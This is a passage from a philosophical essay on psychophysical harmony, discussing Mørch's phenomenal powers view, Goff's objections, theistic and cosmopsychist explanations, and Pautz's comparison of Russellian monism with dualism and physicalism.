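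There are still four because, on Mørch's view, feelings determine powers but powers need not determine feelings. She says that someone who knew only what pain does could not work out how it feels. So A and C might feel different and do the same thing. This could be harmless, because perhaps every feeling that makes people try to escape it, by virtue of how it feels, is some kind of unpleasantness. Then (C, D) might give us an unfamiliar sort of pain when we burn ourselves, but it would still be a pain and a reason to withdraw.

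Quiddities with no feeling at all are harder to exclude. If one of them could have the power of a painlike quiddity, people made of such quiddities would withdraw from fires and feel nothing. Mørch sees no way to rule this out except by holding that all causal powers are phenomenal. She argues that we can't positively conceive of any other kind, and that we shouldn't posit an unknown kind when we have a familiar one. This is a reason not to believe in unfelt powers, but it is weak evidence that they are impossible. Her position is also hard to combine with the panprotopsychist version because, as she points out, it is not clearly inconceivable that something like pain that nobody experiences would fail to make anyone avoid anything.

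The main drawback of the view is that a Russellian monist who uses it against the lottery must say that some mismatch worlds are not really conceivable. She must reject step 2 of Pautz's argument, the claim that mismatched experience is as clearly conceivable as absent experience. She can say that the orange world seems conceivable because we imagine the taste of rotten flesh too faintly, or leave out its unpleasantness without noticing.

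Mørch's conditional argument doesn't establish that feelings must have powers. It leaves conceivable a world where feelings have none and bodies move as they do here through brute regularity. If "structure" covers only how things are arranged and which regularities they follow, such a world could have the same structure as ours and any experiences whatever. To exclude it, the monist needs the claim about the ideal reasoner, which hardly anyone can confirm by attending to their own pains. Without that claim, the monist has to accept as a brute fact that feelings have powers in our world. That is still an improvement, because it is one general fact that doesn't itself involve any match.

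Goff (2018), in *Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View*, raises a further problem. He rejects physicalism because he thinks introspection reveals the essential nature of our experiences but nothing about neurons. But he asks why, if pain has a power that only an ideal reasoner could discern, it couldn't also have a physical nature that only an ideal reasoner could discern. Mørch has replied that we may be ideal reasoners about one aspect of pain and not another. Goff accepts that this is coherent but asks how the two cases differ, since neither involves complex mathematics or subtle concepts.

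### Whether the powers of particles add up

So far the powers belong to quiddities, but the problem of psychophysical luck concerns what people feel. A person's pain and her withdrawal both depend on many quiddities. Even if each quiddity's feeling suits its own behaviour, it isn't obvious that her pain will suit her withdrawal.

Gravity pulls down both children on a seesaw, but the lighter one goes up. Similarly, particles that only attract one another could make up a machine that pushes things away. If attraction comes from something pleasurelike, as in Mørch's example, then pleasurelike quiddities could make a hand withdraw from a stove, even though one might expect so many small pleasures to add up to a large one. Electric charge raises a difficulty even for a single particle, since an electron repels other electrons and attracts protons. If the electron's quiddity is painlike when the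 electron repels, it is hard to say what that quiddity is like when the electron attracts.

We can state what the monist needs with the notation used earlier, in which *f*(*q*, *a*) is the experience that quiddities *q* yield in arrangement *a*. Let *g*(*q*, *a*) be what those quiddities together make the person do, and let *p* assign to each experience the power it has by its own nature. Then, setting interference aside, the view requires that

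> *p*(*f*(*q*, *a*)) = *g*(*q*, *a*)

for every possible *q* and *a*. In principle, physicists can work out *g* by adding up forces. Nobody knows *f*, so nobody can check whether the equation holds. A monist could avoid the problem by saying that a whole person's pain has new powers that don't come from her particles. But then her particles would sometimes move in ways that physics doesn't predict, and causal closure would fail.

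One critic of the view imagines a scientist who rewires someone's brain so that the neural activity underlying pain leads her to seek more of it. A defender must say either that this is impossible or that the activity no longer feels like pain after the operation. A Russellian monist can say the second fairly easily, because the operation changes how the brain is arranged, and that arrangement helps determine experience. But then what a patch of brain contributes to someone's experience depends on where its signals go, which is close to what standard physicalists who define pain by its effects have always said.

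### From trying to moving

The phenomenal powers view explains why you try to pull your hand away when you touch a hot stove, but not why your hand moves. Hume observed that any effort could conceivably fail to produce the movement it aims at, and Mørch agrees. Your effort might instead affect something unconnected with your hand, like the distant candle in an example from Cutter and Crummett.

The gap is serious because harmony includes a match between experience and behaviour. Natural selection alone can't close it. If animals' attempts to avoid things regularly led them to approach those things, selection would favour animals that found food painful, just as it would if pain itself caused pursuit.

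Mørch considers accepting as a brute principle that attempts tend to cause the actions they aim at. She admits that this might seem to replace two laws, one for pain and one for pleasure, with two others. She replies that if her view also covers hunger, fear, anger and love, the same two principles replace many laws. This is a fair reply about economy, but the brute principle is itself a kind of harmony, since it pairs each attempt with the movement that would make it succeed.

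Mørch also suggests that attempts have powers of their own, because there is something it is like to try to do a particular thing. She thinks we see the power of attempts less clearly than the power of pain because pain and the attempt it causes are both in the mind, whereas the hand movement an attempt causes is not. Trying and failing to remember a name looks like a counterexample, since remembering seems to happen wholly in the mind. Mørch answers that remembering probably relies on parts of the brain outside the conscious mind. She may be right, but her answer requires accepting a necessary connection that we can't fully see, as people usually do with billiard balls.

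Wright (2023), in *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?*, argues that Mørch's explanation is unsatisfactory unless the self also has certain causal powers. A self that acts on its motives might supply what the explanation lacks. But a Russellian monist would have to build the self's powers out of the powers of particles, and so would again face the problem of how powers combine.

### Powers and reasons

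In *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, Saad (2022) asks why the causal powers of experiences match the reasons they give. He thinks this question arises even if experiences have their powers by nature. Conceivably, some kinds of experience could give a reason for one response but by their nature cause another, and Saad asks why ours cause the responses they give reasons for. He thinks it isn't enough to reply that only such fitting kinds are possible, unless we can explain why.

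Mørch's treatment of pain suggests an explanation, which is that the same unpleasantness both makes you try to escape and gives you a reason to. If so, the match between pain's effects and the reasons it gives you isn't a coincidence, and an experience that is as unpleasant as pain but attracts you as pleasure does isn't a real possibility. The explanation works well for feelings we can recognise as good or bad. It less clearly works for an experience of something round, which gives you a reason to believe that something round is there but doesn't obviously push you towards believing it.

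Goff suspects that Mørch has mistaken a connection between pain and reasons for a causal connection. He finds it conceivable that pain could make some odd creature pursue it, even because of how it feels. The idea seems absurd to us, he says, because it would be deeply irrational to pursue pain for its own sake. He compares this with the idea of a person whose experiences of red and green are swapped, which doesn't strike anyone as absurd. Colour experiences presumably have as much causal power as pains do, but they don't have such strong implications for what we ought to do, so the sense of absurdity about pain seems to come from its connection with reasons.

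Mørch replies that we can test this by supposing that nothing is good or bad. Nothing would then be wrong with pursuing pain, but she finds it no easier to conceive of pain making someone pursue it. Goff might say instead that we are tacitly imagining a rational agent, and that avoiding pain is part of what "rational" means. Mørch thinks that if feelings have their effects because of how they feel, we can't conceive of an agent who isn't rational in this sense.

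Her test is good, but people who try it may get different results, and Goff's report that he can conceive of the case is also evidence. The colour example is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that colours have as much power as pains, and Mørch thinks colours may have very little.

Goff instead proposes that pain is one aspect of a larger property, pain+, whose other aspects we can't introspect. Pain+ necessarily makes people try to avoid it, but pain alone does not. On this view, pain contributes to what people do as part of pain+. But this doesn't remove the luck, because if pain could combine with different hidden aspects and lead to pursuit, we would want to know why it is combined with aspects that lead to avoidance.

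### Pains that don't bother people and colours that don't move them

Pain asymbolia looks like a counterexample, because people with this disorder make no effort to avoid their pain. Mørch answers, much as Kahane did about dislike, that the unpleasantness missing from their pain is itself a feeling. She compares pain to flavour, which seems to be a single experience until a cold removes the smell and leaves a dull taste. Her claim therefore covers only pain that includes its usual unpleasantness.

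The restriction is legitimate as long as we identify unpleasantness by how it feels and not by what people do about it. But it makes the view hard to refute. When experienced meditators say that pain no longer troubles them, Mørch can reply that meditation has changed the pain, or has removed only the fear that made it worse, or has produced a feeling of peace that outweighs it. She accepts that pain that felt exactly as usual but came with no inclination to avoid it would refute her. Some meditators would probably describe their experience this way, but she doesn't regard their reports as decisive because others would disagree.

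Colours and sounds present the opposite difficulty, since they don't seem to push people towards doing anything. Mørch suggests that red might be slightly exciting and blue slightly calming, and that we don't notice because stronger feelings are always present. Or colours might affect people only in combination with beliefs, as when someone who takes red as a sign of danger steps back.

Langsam offers the more useful idea that sensory experiences have the power to produce beliefs, and that attention determines which ones. If you attend to the world, an experience of red makes you believe there is something red in front of you. If you attend to the experience, it makes you believe you are having an experience with that quality.

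Langsam's view would extend the phenomenal powers view from hedonic harmony to epistemic and semantic harmony. In Pautz's dark world, a goalkeeper sees only blackness but describes the shot in detail. If Langsam is right, the goalkeeper's visual experience should make him believe that everything is black. He could believe in the shot only if something else produced that belief, so the monist would again need to hold that only fitting experiences could have the power to produce it.

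Mørch thinks Langsam's idea is promising but finds the connection less clearly necessary than in the case of pain. It is hard to say what attention is, and philosophers disagree about whether having a belief feels like anything. If a belief is only a physical state that affects speech and behaviour, it seems easy to conceive of an experience of red that makes someone believe she is looking at something green.

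### Learning to dislike pain

A rival explanation from 2024 accepts James's correlations without positing the powers. On this account, no sensation is pleasant or unpleasant to begin with. If a red light comes on whenever an animal gets an electric shock, the animal soon learns to avoid the light. Similarly, the sensation we call pain accompanies damage to the body from very early in life, so we learn to interpret it as bad and to avoid it. In the same way, we learn to interpret as good the sensations that accompany things we need.

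This account handles some cases better than Mørch's does. Colours are neutral because they don't reliably accompany either harm or benefit. Nervousness accompanies both, so it can be horrible before a speech and enjoyable before a date. The pain of pressing a fingernail into your palm hardly bothers you, but you would be alarmed to feel the same sensation in your eyeball for no apparent reason. The account also gives a first-person example of enjoying the pain of biting the inside of one cheek until the biting is about to do damage.

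The account also casts doubt on the story of Maya. When we imagine her first pain, we draw on a lifetime of our own pains, nearly all of which came with some injury or threat. We may be crediting her with knowledge that took us years to acquire. Mørch anticipated an objection like this and replied that associations, learned or inborn, don't make their opposites inconceivable. Even small children seem to expect that one object can't move another without touching it, but anyone can imagine an object doing so. Her reply is reasonable, although few associations start as early or have as few exceptions as the one between pain and harm.

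The learning account has its own difficulty with the word "bad". On this account, we unconsciously interpret a sensation as bad, and it feels unpleasant when we do. If unpleasantness is nothing more than this, pain is bad only because of how we are disposed to respond to it, and it is hard to explain why agony would be bad for Cutter and Crummett's bodiless mind, which has no such dispositions. If the interpretation also changes how the whole experience feels, as the account's author believes, we can ask why interpreting a sensation as bad makes the experience feel awful and not delightful, which is very close to the question that learning was meant to answer.

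A Russellian monist who is content with the thinner notion of unpleasantness could use it to remove the luck from pleasure and pain. People in the orange world have the same brain structure as we do, so they have learned the same responses. They would interpret the taste of rotten flesh as good, and in this sense they would enjoy their oranges as much as we do. They could still be wrong about which other tastes this taste resembles.

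## Whether purpose or design explains the match

Perhaps experiences fit behaviour because it is good that they do. A creator might have arranged the fit, or the world might tend towards good outcomes without anyone arranging it. Cutter and Crummett argue that harmony is strong evidence for theism, the view that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being created the universe. Their target is naturalistic atheism, on which the universe has no purpose. They accept that harmony might equally support other views on which the world is directed towards value, such as John Leslie's axiarchism, which holds that the world exists because it ought to.

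### The likelihood comparison

The argument depends on a comparison of two probabilities, where ≫ means "is much greater than":

> P(harmony | theism) ≫ P(harmony | atheism)

Cutter and Crummett see no reason to expect harmony if nobody designed the world. Nearly all conceivable ways of pairing experiences with brain states produce a mismatch, including the simplest. For example, a law that paired every physical state with the same buzzing experience would be simpler than whatever produces our experiences. But a good God would have a reason to want harmony, because harmony allows creatures to respond rationally to evidence, act sensibly on their desires and know something about their own experiences.

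Bayes' theorem tells us how far this should change our minds:

> P(theism | harmony) / P(atheism | harmony) = [P(theism) / P(atheism)] × [P(harmony | theism) / P(harmony | atheism)]

Cutter and Crummett give an example with made-up numbers. Suppose that before considering harmony you think theism is a tenth as probable as atheism, and that harmony is 50 times more likely if theism is true than if atheism is true, a figure they consider very conservative. Then 1/10 × 50 = 5, so you should now think theism five times as probable as atheism. If these are the only two options, the probability of theism rises from about 9 per cent to about 83 per cent.

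The argument can work even if harmony is unlikely on theism. If the stars spelled out "I am the Alpha and the Omega", this would be powerful evidence for God. The chance that God would write exactly that message is surely below one in 10,000, but the chance of its appearing without God is far smaller.

Robert Adams and Richard Swinburne had already argued for God from the links between brains and experiences, partly because they seem so complicated. Cutter and Crummett think complexity alone shows little. If physicists found that a new particle obeyed an enormous list of basic laws, this would hardly be evidence for God unless the laws did something valuable. So a Russellian monist can't answer Cutter and Crummett's argument just by showing that her theory has fewer basic laws than dualism. László Bernáth argues from harmony to God in a book on free will. Békefi (2025), responding in *Bernáth's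 Theistic Arguments*, says the argument doesn't depend on free will.

One might object that we have no idea what God would do. Donahue's *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning* discusses this objection to the argument that God adjusted the constants of physics to permit life. One possible reply is to define theism as belief in a God who wants life, or in our case harmony, but this makes the hypothesis less probable to begin with. Cutter and Crummett illustrate the danger with a God whose favourite arrangement of stars is the one we see. This hypothesis predicts the night sky perfectly, but nobody should believe it, because countless rival hypotheses posit Gods with other favourites. Their own argument avoids the danger only if a good God would want harmony because it is valuable. That seems reasonable, but it hardly tells us whether the ratio is 50 or 5,000.

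### What a designer could choose

On dualism, God would produce harmony by choosing the psychophysical laws. On Russellian monism, God would choose which quiddities fill the basic roles, and our experiences would follow from those quiddities and our structure. The harmony that Pautz compares to winning a lottery would then be the result of God's choice. Cutter and Crummett say that theism explains harmony as naturally on Russellian monism as on dualism, but God may have fewer options when choosing quiddities than when choosing laws.

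In the earlier example with ten kinds of brain state, a dualist's God could choose the one harmonious pattern of feelings out of 1,024. A Russellian monist's God could choose among only thirty assignments of quiddities, and could not change what each assignment yields if how quiddities combine is necessary. On the earlier assumption of equal chances, there was only about a 3 per cent chance that at least one of the thirty yielded harmony.

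Suppose God would certainly choose harmony if it were available. Harmony is then 1,024 times more likely on theism than on atheism for the dualist, but only about 30 times more likely for the Russellian monist. Starting from odds of 1 to 10 that God exists, the dualist should end up at about 100 to 1 in favour and the monist at about 3 to 1. This difference may disappear if there are infinitely many candidate quiddities, or if God could adjust the physics to suit the quiddities.

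If only our quiddities could fill the roles, as some monists say, then God could not choose which quiddities fill them. Harmony is then no more likely if God exists than if God doesn't, unless God could choose a different structure. Cutter and Crummett answer a similar objection from physicalists, and we can apply their answer here. If you thought an island's boulders were probably too heavy for anyone to move, but then found them standing in a neat circle, you should conclude that people had been there before you and could move the boulders after all. Similarly, harmony might persuade a monist both that God exists and that other quiddities were possible. This reasoning has little force for someone who is nearly certain that the quiddities are necessary, or for someone who accepts the phenomenal powers view, which offers another explanation of at least part of the match.

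Pautz is right that a Russellian monist can no longer claim that her theory is simple if she adds God to it just to explain harmony. If she already believes in God, the explanation doesn't make her view any more complex. But a dualist who believes in God can say just as easily that God chose harmonious laws, so harmony no longer gives either an advantage over the other.

A theist also has less reason to be a Russellian monist. God's mind presumably doesn't consist of quiddities that fill physical roles, so a theist already believes in a consciousness with no physical basis and can't say that all consciousness is physical, even in the broad sense. She can still be a Russellian monist about human beings, and Leidenhag (2021), in *Why a Panpsychist Should Adopt Theism*, recommends combining panpsychism with belief in God.

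### Other gods and the evidence of suffering

Pautz asks why we shouldn't instead believe in a God whose main goal was to create cheese, since there is so much cheese on earth, or in one who loves suffering, since there is so much of that. Cutter and Crummett reply that a God who knows everything knows what there is reason to do, and would naturally be moved by those reasons. Since everyone has reason to produce valuable things, God would want to produce them. No similar argument supports belief in a God who cares only about cheese.

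The suffering-loving God is a more serious rival. Stephen Law has argued that the evidence for a good God supports an evil one about equally well. But harmony is surprising if God wants as much suffering as possible. Such a God could have swapped pleasure and pain, so that people spent their lives pursuing agony, whereas our pains tend to make us get away from what causes them. So harmony favours a good God over an evil one, even if the amount of suffering favours the evil one.

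The reply about cheese assumes that reasons move God, which is itself a kind of harmony. Naturalism Next's *A Comprehensive Critique of the Argument from Psychophysical Harmony* (2023) objects that theism faces a "revenge problem". One way to develop this objection is to ask why God's awareness of what is good leads God to do it. We can conceive of a powerful mind that sees what is good and does the opposite. A theist might answer that God's nature is necessary, but necessity alone doesn't explain a pattern, as we saw with the sums of odd numbers. A better answer is that God is perfectly simple, so God's knowledge and will are the same thing. Many people find it hard to understand how they could be the same. If they aren't, the theist has explained countless matches in creatures by one unexplained match in God. That would still be progress, provided God isn't too improbable for other reasons.

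Pautz suspects that God's existence is too improbable at the outset. If the odds against it are a billion to one, a likelihood ratio of 50 reduces them only to 20 million to one. Cutter and Crummett complain that philosophers dismiss the theistic explanation too quickly, even when they have no other. They consider theism fairly simple because it says that the foundation of everything is a single mind with a few unlimited features, such as power and knowledge. Scientists likewise prefer a law that holds everywhere to one with an exception for a one-inch patch of a distant star system. The comparison explains why unlimited knowledge is a simpler hypothesis than knowledge of everything except one digit of pi, but it doesn't show that an unlimited mind is likely to exist. Someone who thinks that all minds depend on matter will start by giving theism a low probability.

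Suffering also counts against a good God. Cutter and Crummett think harmony may be so much likelier on theism that it would outweigh suffering even if there were only a very small chance of a good explanation for suffering. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that God has a sufficient reason to allow the suffering we see, and that otherwise God would have prevented it. If that suffering was certain without God, it cuts the odds in favour of theism to a hundredth of what they were. Harmony more than makes up for this if it is a thousand times likelier on theism, but not if it is only 50 times likelier, the conservative figure that seemed safe in the original example.

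A Russellian monist might have an explanation for suffering that a dualist lacks. If God had only a few assignments of quiddities to choose from, perhaps none gave people fitting experiences without also making severe burns agonizing. However, the fewer assignments God had, the less likely it was that any of them would be harmonious. If the monist uses these limits to explain why God allowed the suffering, she must therefore also take them into account when she calculates how likely harmony was.

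Naturalism Next also objects that the argument understates the evidence, because our world is much less harmonious than it appears. For example, someone with an addiction may keep seeking a drug that she no longer enjoys. Suppose harmony is 50 times likelier on theism than on atheism but, given harmony, many exceptions are ten times likelier on atheism. Then what we observe is only 5 times likelier on theism, and with prior odds of 1 to 10, atheism remains twice as probable as theism. These numbers are invented too, but they show that the argument should start from the degree of harmony we find, not from harmony in general.

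Saad asks why a designer who wanted harmony between experience and behaviour didn't make more of it. If only living things are conscious, only a tiny fraction of the matter in the universe has any experiences, let alone fitting ones. The designer could have given most physical things experiences that fit their behaviour, an arrangement Saad calls "panharmonic panpsychism". This objection works against a God who wants as many matches as possible, but Cutter and Crummett's God wants creatures who can understand their surroundings and act for reasons. An electron would not be such a creature even if its experiences fit its behaviour. Cutter and Crummett would still need to explain why such creatures seem so scarce.

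### Laws that mention reasons

Harmony could also be a purpose of the world even if nobody designed the world. Pautz objects to the idea that the universe tends to be simple or good, on the grounds that the psychophysical laws of many mismatch worlds needn't be less simple or good than ours. A general tendency towards simplicity would probably favour the world of buzzing, so a law that explained harmony would have to be more specific.

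Saad proposed a law of this sort in 2019, before he argued that harmony supports panpsychism. As Cutter and Crummett describe it, an experience causes whatever physical state is the most appropriate response to it, subject to certain constraints. Suppose you burn your hand on a stove and feel pain. The pain gives you a reason to pull away, so under this law it causes a brain state that makes you do so. If burns had felt delightful, the same law would have made you keep your hand on the stove. If such a law held, natural selection could explain why burns hurt, as William James hoped.

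The proposal makes harmony hard to disturb, but a Russellian monist can't easily accept it. For the law to make any difference, the brain must sometimes enter states that physics alone would not predict. This violates causal closure, which interactionist dualists already reject but Russellian monists hope to keep.

Cutter and Crummett suggest a version that respects closure by having brain states determine experiences. A brain state produces whichever experience gives the best reasons for what that state does. If a state makes people withdraw from something and complain about it, the law pairs the state with an experience that gives them a reason to withdraw and makes the complaint true. But several experiences might suit a state equally well. A burning pain and an unfamiliar but equally unpleasant sensation both give a reason to withdraw, so the law would need a further condition to determine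 which of them people feel.

This version doesn't fit Russellian monism neatly either, because on that theory quiddities and structure already determine what people experience. The monist could say that the law determines which quiddities fill the basic roles, favouring those that would give creatures the best reasons for their behaviour. If quiddities are uniform and never change, which ones fill the roles would then have had to depend on brains that formed billions of years later. Or she could treat the law as a principle of combination, so that the quiddities in a brain always combine into the experience that best fits what the brain does. A primitivist might welcome this, since one principle could replace her long list of grounding laws. But what people experience would then depend almost entirely on function, and the character of the quiddities would explain very little.

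A law that mentions reasons may seem as lucky as the match it is meant to explain, which is why Saad came to doubt this sort of explanation. In his later work, he asks why our world should have such a law when so many others would not have produced harmony, and he notes that the basic laws we know of don't mention reasons. There could also have been a perverse law, just as simple as his, by which each experience causes the least appropriate response.

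Even so, one lucky law can require less luck than many separate matches. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 100 chance that experiences obey some basic law about reasons, and that a fitting law and a perverse one are equally likely. The chance of a fitting law is then 1 in 200. If there is no such law, the chance that all ten brain states have matching feelings is 1 in 1,024. After ten matches, the fitting law is therefore about five times as probable as coincidence. But if you had given laws about reasons only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, coincidence would still be about two thousand times as probable as the fitting law. The case for the law therefore depends on whether reasons could figure in a basic law. Cutter and Crummett add that such a law would itself be evidence for God, and that anyone who accepts it as a brute fact has given up naturalistic atheism.

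A law about reasons also needs states to which it applies. In *The Problem of Nomological Harmony*, Cutter and Saad ask why the laws of nature apply to the states of the universe, since the universe could have begun in a state to which none of its laws applied. Schmid extends the question to consciousness and argues that several solutions to the older puzzles face new challenges there. Saad's 2019 law, for example, covers what happens once someone has an experience, so it can't explain why anyone has experiences. The version that runs from brain to experience does better, as long as there are brain states to which it applies.

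### The fit of conscious thoughts

In *Conscious thought and the cognitive fine-tuning problem*, Goff (2017) considered laws of this sort as a solution to a puzzle about thinking. Some philosophers hold that a conscious thought is a special kind of experience, different from any sight, sound or bodily feeling, and that how someone functions doesn't settle which thoughts of this kind she has. If they are right, her thoughts, her sensory experiences and what she is disposed to do all have to match.

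Cutter and Crummett illustrate the puzzle with someone who is about to take a beer from the fridge. She consciously believes that there is beer in it and consciously wants some. This belief and desire make sense of her action, but her physical state could conceivably have come with the belief that the fridge was full of snakes and a strong desire to avoid them. Thoughts also tend to suit sensory experiences. People who see a table usually then think that there is a table there, though they could conceivably have thought about anything.

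Goff discusses three solutions: God intervenes, the laws of nature involve value, or thinkers have a basic capacity to respond to reasons. He calls them all "wildly at odds with naturalism". Saad thinks Goff frames the puzzle too narrowly. The puzzle arises equally if conscious thoughts are made of sensory experiences such as inner speech, and pains and pleasures raise a similar puzzle without involving thoughts.

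A basic capacity to respond to reasons looks less arbitrary than a law that happens to favour good responses. If someone understands that smoke gives her a reason to leave, we don't usually need another law to explain why she heads for the door. But a Russellian monist who accepts causal closure has to explain how this capacity arises from particles that obey physics. The particles would carry her to the door whether or not she understood anything, so we can still ask why understanding accompanies their movements. A monist could avoid this question if the capacity belonged to something more basic than particles.

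### A universe with aims

Goff (2018) went on to develop a view of this kind in *Did the universe design itself?*, drawing on panpsychism and Russellian monism to explain why the laws of physics and the early state of the universe permit life. Cosmopsychism holds that the basic conscious subject is the universe as a whole. As Chan and Chan (2024) describe it in *On Philip Goff's case for agentive cosmopsychism*, a critical examination of Goff's argument, agentive cosmopsychism adds that the universe can recognise facts about value and respond to them. Goff says that the universe fine-tuned its own laws. He presents this as a way to make sense of axiarchism, because the universe's mind could "mediate between value facts and cosmological facts" (quoted in *Philip Goff returns with panpsychism*, Why Evolution Is True, 2018).

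Goff's argument concerns life, but one could extend it to harmony. A conscious universe might have chosen quiddities that give its creatures fitting experiences. This is a stranger choice than God's, because on this view the quiddities are presumably aspects of the universe's own experience, so it would be choosing its own basic nature. It might be easier for the universe to keep its quiddities and choose physical laws to suit them. Since Goff already supposes that the universe can adjust the laws, it could have adjusted them so that creatures withdraw from what the existing quiddities make painful.

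Goff claims that his view is more economical than theism because it involves nothing supernatural. A panpsychist who already thinks that the universe is conscious adds less to her theory by giving the universe aims than by positing a separate God. But a conscious universe needn't have aims, and Goff earlier suggested that its consciousness might be a mere "mess". Why Evolution Is True objects that a universe that has purposes and acts on them differs from God only in having less power. The view is also less economical for panprotopsychists, who would have to add a cosmic mind as well as its aims.

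The limits on the universe's power are meant to explain suffering. In an interview that Mind Matters (2023) quotes, Goff says that the laws of physics track the universe's limited capacities, so the problem of evil doesn't arise. Cawdron prefers to give up the universe's perfect goodness, according to the abstract that exapologist (2023), in *Cawdron's New Paper on Agentive Cosmopsychism and the Problem of Evil*, reproduces. Either answer makes harmony harder to predict. A weak universe might have been unable to arrange fitting experiences, and one that wasn't perfectly good might not have cared about them. (Goff has since moved towards what he calls a heretical form of Christianity, according to *Philip Goff*, a review of his book *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* in *The ISCAST Journal*. The book argues for a "Limited Designer".)

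Philosophy Now's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose* raises a "purpose-summing" problem, similar to the problem of how small subjects could add up to a large one. The purposes we know best belong to individuals, and it is hard to see how they could add up to a purpose for the whole universe. A cosmopsychist can answer that the universe's purpose comes first and isn't a sum, but must then explain how one subject with one set of aims contains many people with conflicting aims.

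*Consciousness and Fundamental Fine-Tuning* uses an argument from Franz Brentano to show that some luck remains. To fine-tune itself, a universe must be able to recognise what is valuable, favour it and act effectively. Agentive cosmopsychism doesn't explain why ours has precisely these features. A conscious universe could conceivably have been indifferent to value, or have loved agony. This is particularly awkward when we extend Goff's view to harmony, because a mind that sees what is good and does it is already harmonious.

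Whether one cosmic match is less lucky than many human ones depends partly on the number of human matches. Suppose the chance that a conscious universe has suitable aims and can carry them out is one in a thousand. If there are ten kinds of brain state, and each has an even chance of being paired with a fitting feeling, the chance that all ten fit by accident is 1 in 1,024, which is almost the same. With twenty kinds, the chance of an accidental fit falls to about one in a million, while the chance of suitable aims is unchanged. But this comparison assumes that each feeling fits independently of the others. If a few principles of combination settle them all, an accidental fit is more likely than these figures suggest, and there is less for the universe's aims to explain.

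## Whether physicalism and dualism do better

Pautz argues against Russellian monism by comparing it with its rivals, so his case depends on how well those theories handle psychophysical luck and on what else their defenders must accept. He is attacking Chalmers's claim that Russellian monism has the virtues of dualism and physicalism and the vices of neither. He calls this the Hegelian synthesis argument, after the idea that two opposed views can be replaced by a third that keeps what was right in both.

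The argument compares the theories on simplicity and on whether they allow zombies. Standard physicalism is simple, but it rules out zombies, which seem conceivable. Dualism allows zombies but needs a long list of psychophysical laws. Russellian monism seems to do well on both points, since it allows structural zombies and holds that experiences are made of the same few quiddities as everything else. Pautz doubts that any single version does well on both, and he thinks a fair comparison should also include other problems, such as luck.

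### Counting the laws

The reductive version is about as simple as standard physicalism, because identities don't make a theory more complex. For example, adding that a bachelor is an unmarried man doesn't complicate a theory of society that already mentions bachelors.

The primitivist version has laws where the reductive version has identities. Suppose Russell is looking at a tomato and his brain is in state B+, a certain neural arrangement with certain quiddities. A dualist can say that, by a law of nature, anyone in B+ has an experience of something red and round. The primitivist says the same, but by a law of grounding. Only the dualist's law could have been false, but Pautz points out that both theories need a law for this experience and for every other. If the dualist can replace her list of laws with a general formula that maps brain states to colours, the primitivist can use the same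 formula.

A primitivist might reply that her laws are different because someone who knew the quiddities could work them out by reasoning alone. Pautz answers with two imaginary philosophers who agree about every fundamental law of physics. The Empiricist thinks these laws could have been different and that only observation can reveal them. The Rationalist thinks the laws are necessary and that anyone who fully understood the basic physical properties would see that they must hold. The Rationalist's physics is no simpler than the Empiricist's, because it contains the same laws.

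This shows that calling laws knowable by reasoning doesn't shorten the list of them. But nobody counts "scarlet things are red" as an extra law in a theory of colour, and Chalmers suggested to Pautz that experiences might depend on the brain in the way that being red depends on being scarlet. Pautz replies that scarlet and red are an instance of a general relation between more and less specific properties, whereas no such general relation links a pattern of firing neurons to an experience of red. He seems right. To make her theory simpler than dualism, the primitivist has to derive her laws from a few general principles, as Roelofs hopes to do.

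The primitivist could also say that the laws follow from the essence of experiences. Kit Fine holds that whenever one fact grounds another, the connection follows from the essence of something involved in the second fact. It might then be part of the essence of experiencing red that being in B+ is enough for it. Pautz answers that the primitivist would need a separate truth about essence for each of her old laws, so her theory would be just as complex.

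Pautz also objects that the laws make nature uneven. Butane is just carbon and hydrogen atoms in a certain arrangement, so once the atoms are in place, no further law is needed to produce it. On the primitivist version, everything larger than a particle came about this way until brains evolved, and then an entirely new sort of property appeared. Dualists say much the same. Pautz thinks the choice between the primitivist version and dualism is a toss-up, and that dualism may even be slightly better because it has no combination problem.

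### How identity theorists avoid the luck

Standard physicalism needs no such laws, and Pautz thinks the identity theorists among standard physicalists avoid the luck too. They hold that pain, for example, just is a certain neural state, so there is no distinct experience to match.

Identifying pain with a neural state doesn't by itself explain why the reasons pain gives match its effects. If pain gave a reason to withdraw by its nature, we could still ask why the state that gives this reason is also the one that makes people withdraw. So the identity theorist adds that experiences give reasons because of their causal roles, a view similar to reliabilism about belief. Pautz thinks identity theorists are likely to say this anyway, since it is hard to see how a pattern of firing neurons could give anyone a reason by its nature. On this view, the reasons pain gives would match its effects whichever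 neural state it turned out to be.

However, Pautz thinks the identity theory is false. He argues that seeing a tomato involves a relation to redness and roundness, while one can describe a neural pattern completely without mentioning colours as they look to us. He also finds it conceivable that something with no parts has an experience, though it couldn't have a neural pattern. He finds it obvious that some experiences are good or bad by nature. He concludes that if we have experiences at all, either dualism or emergent physicalism is true, and both face the puzzle.

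This weakens Pautz's case against Russellian monism. The identity theorist does better than the Russellian monist on luck, but only by accepting claims that Pautz rejects. If he is right to reject them, the luck is a problem for every remaining theory that accepts experiences and causal closure, and it gives us no reason to prefer one of these theories to another.

### Whether physicalism predicts which state pain is

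A physicalist who wants to keep the idea that pain is bad by nature could be a functionalist and identify pain with F, a functional state that makes people withdraw. Cutter and Crummett grant that this identity would explain why pain and F always occur together, but they deny that functionalism would have led us to expect pain to be F. On functionalism, pain is only required to be some functional state. Before we know which experiences go with which states, pain might be F or a state that makes people pursue things.

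Suppose there are twenty candidate states, only one of which, F, makes people withdraw, and we have no reason to favour any of them. The probability that pain goes with withdrawal is then 1/20 if functionalism is true, and also 1/20 if dualism is true and a law links pain with one of the twenty states. Functionalists can raise the first probability to 1 by defining functionalism as the claim that pain is F. But if we were 50 per cent confident that pain was one of the twenty states, we should have been only 2.5 per cent confident that it was F. Dualists could do the same by defining dualism as the claim that a law links pain with F.

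Cutter and Crummett use their island of boulders to argue that harmony can even be evidence against functionalism. Finding the boulders in a circle should persuade you that people have visited the island and can move boulders, even if you doubted it beforehand.

The arrangement of the boulders corresponds to the pairing of experiences with functional states, and the visitors correspond to God. The belief that people can't move the boulders corresponds to functionalism, because if experiences are identical to functional states, not even God could change the pairing. Suppose you were 90 per cent sure that people couldn't move the boulders, and you thought there was a 50 per cent chance that people had visited. You then thought there was a 5 per cent chance that people who could move the boulders had visited. Suppose such visitors would make a circle one time in a hundred, and that boulders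 form a circle by accident one time in a billion. After seeing the circle, you should be more than 99.999 per cent sure that visitors made it.

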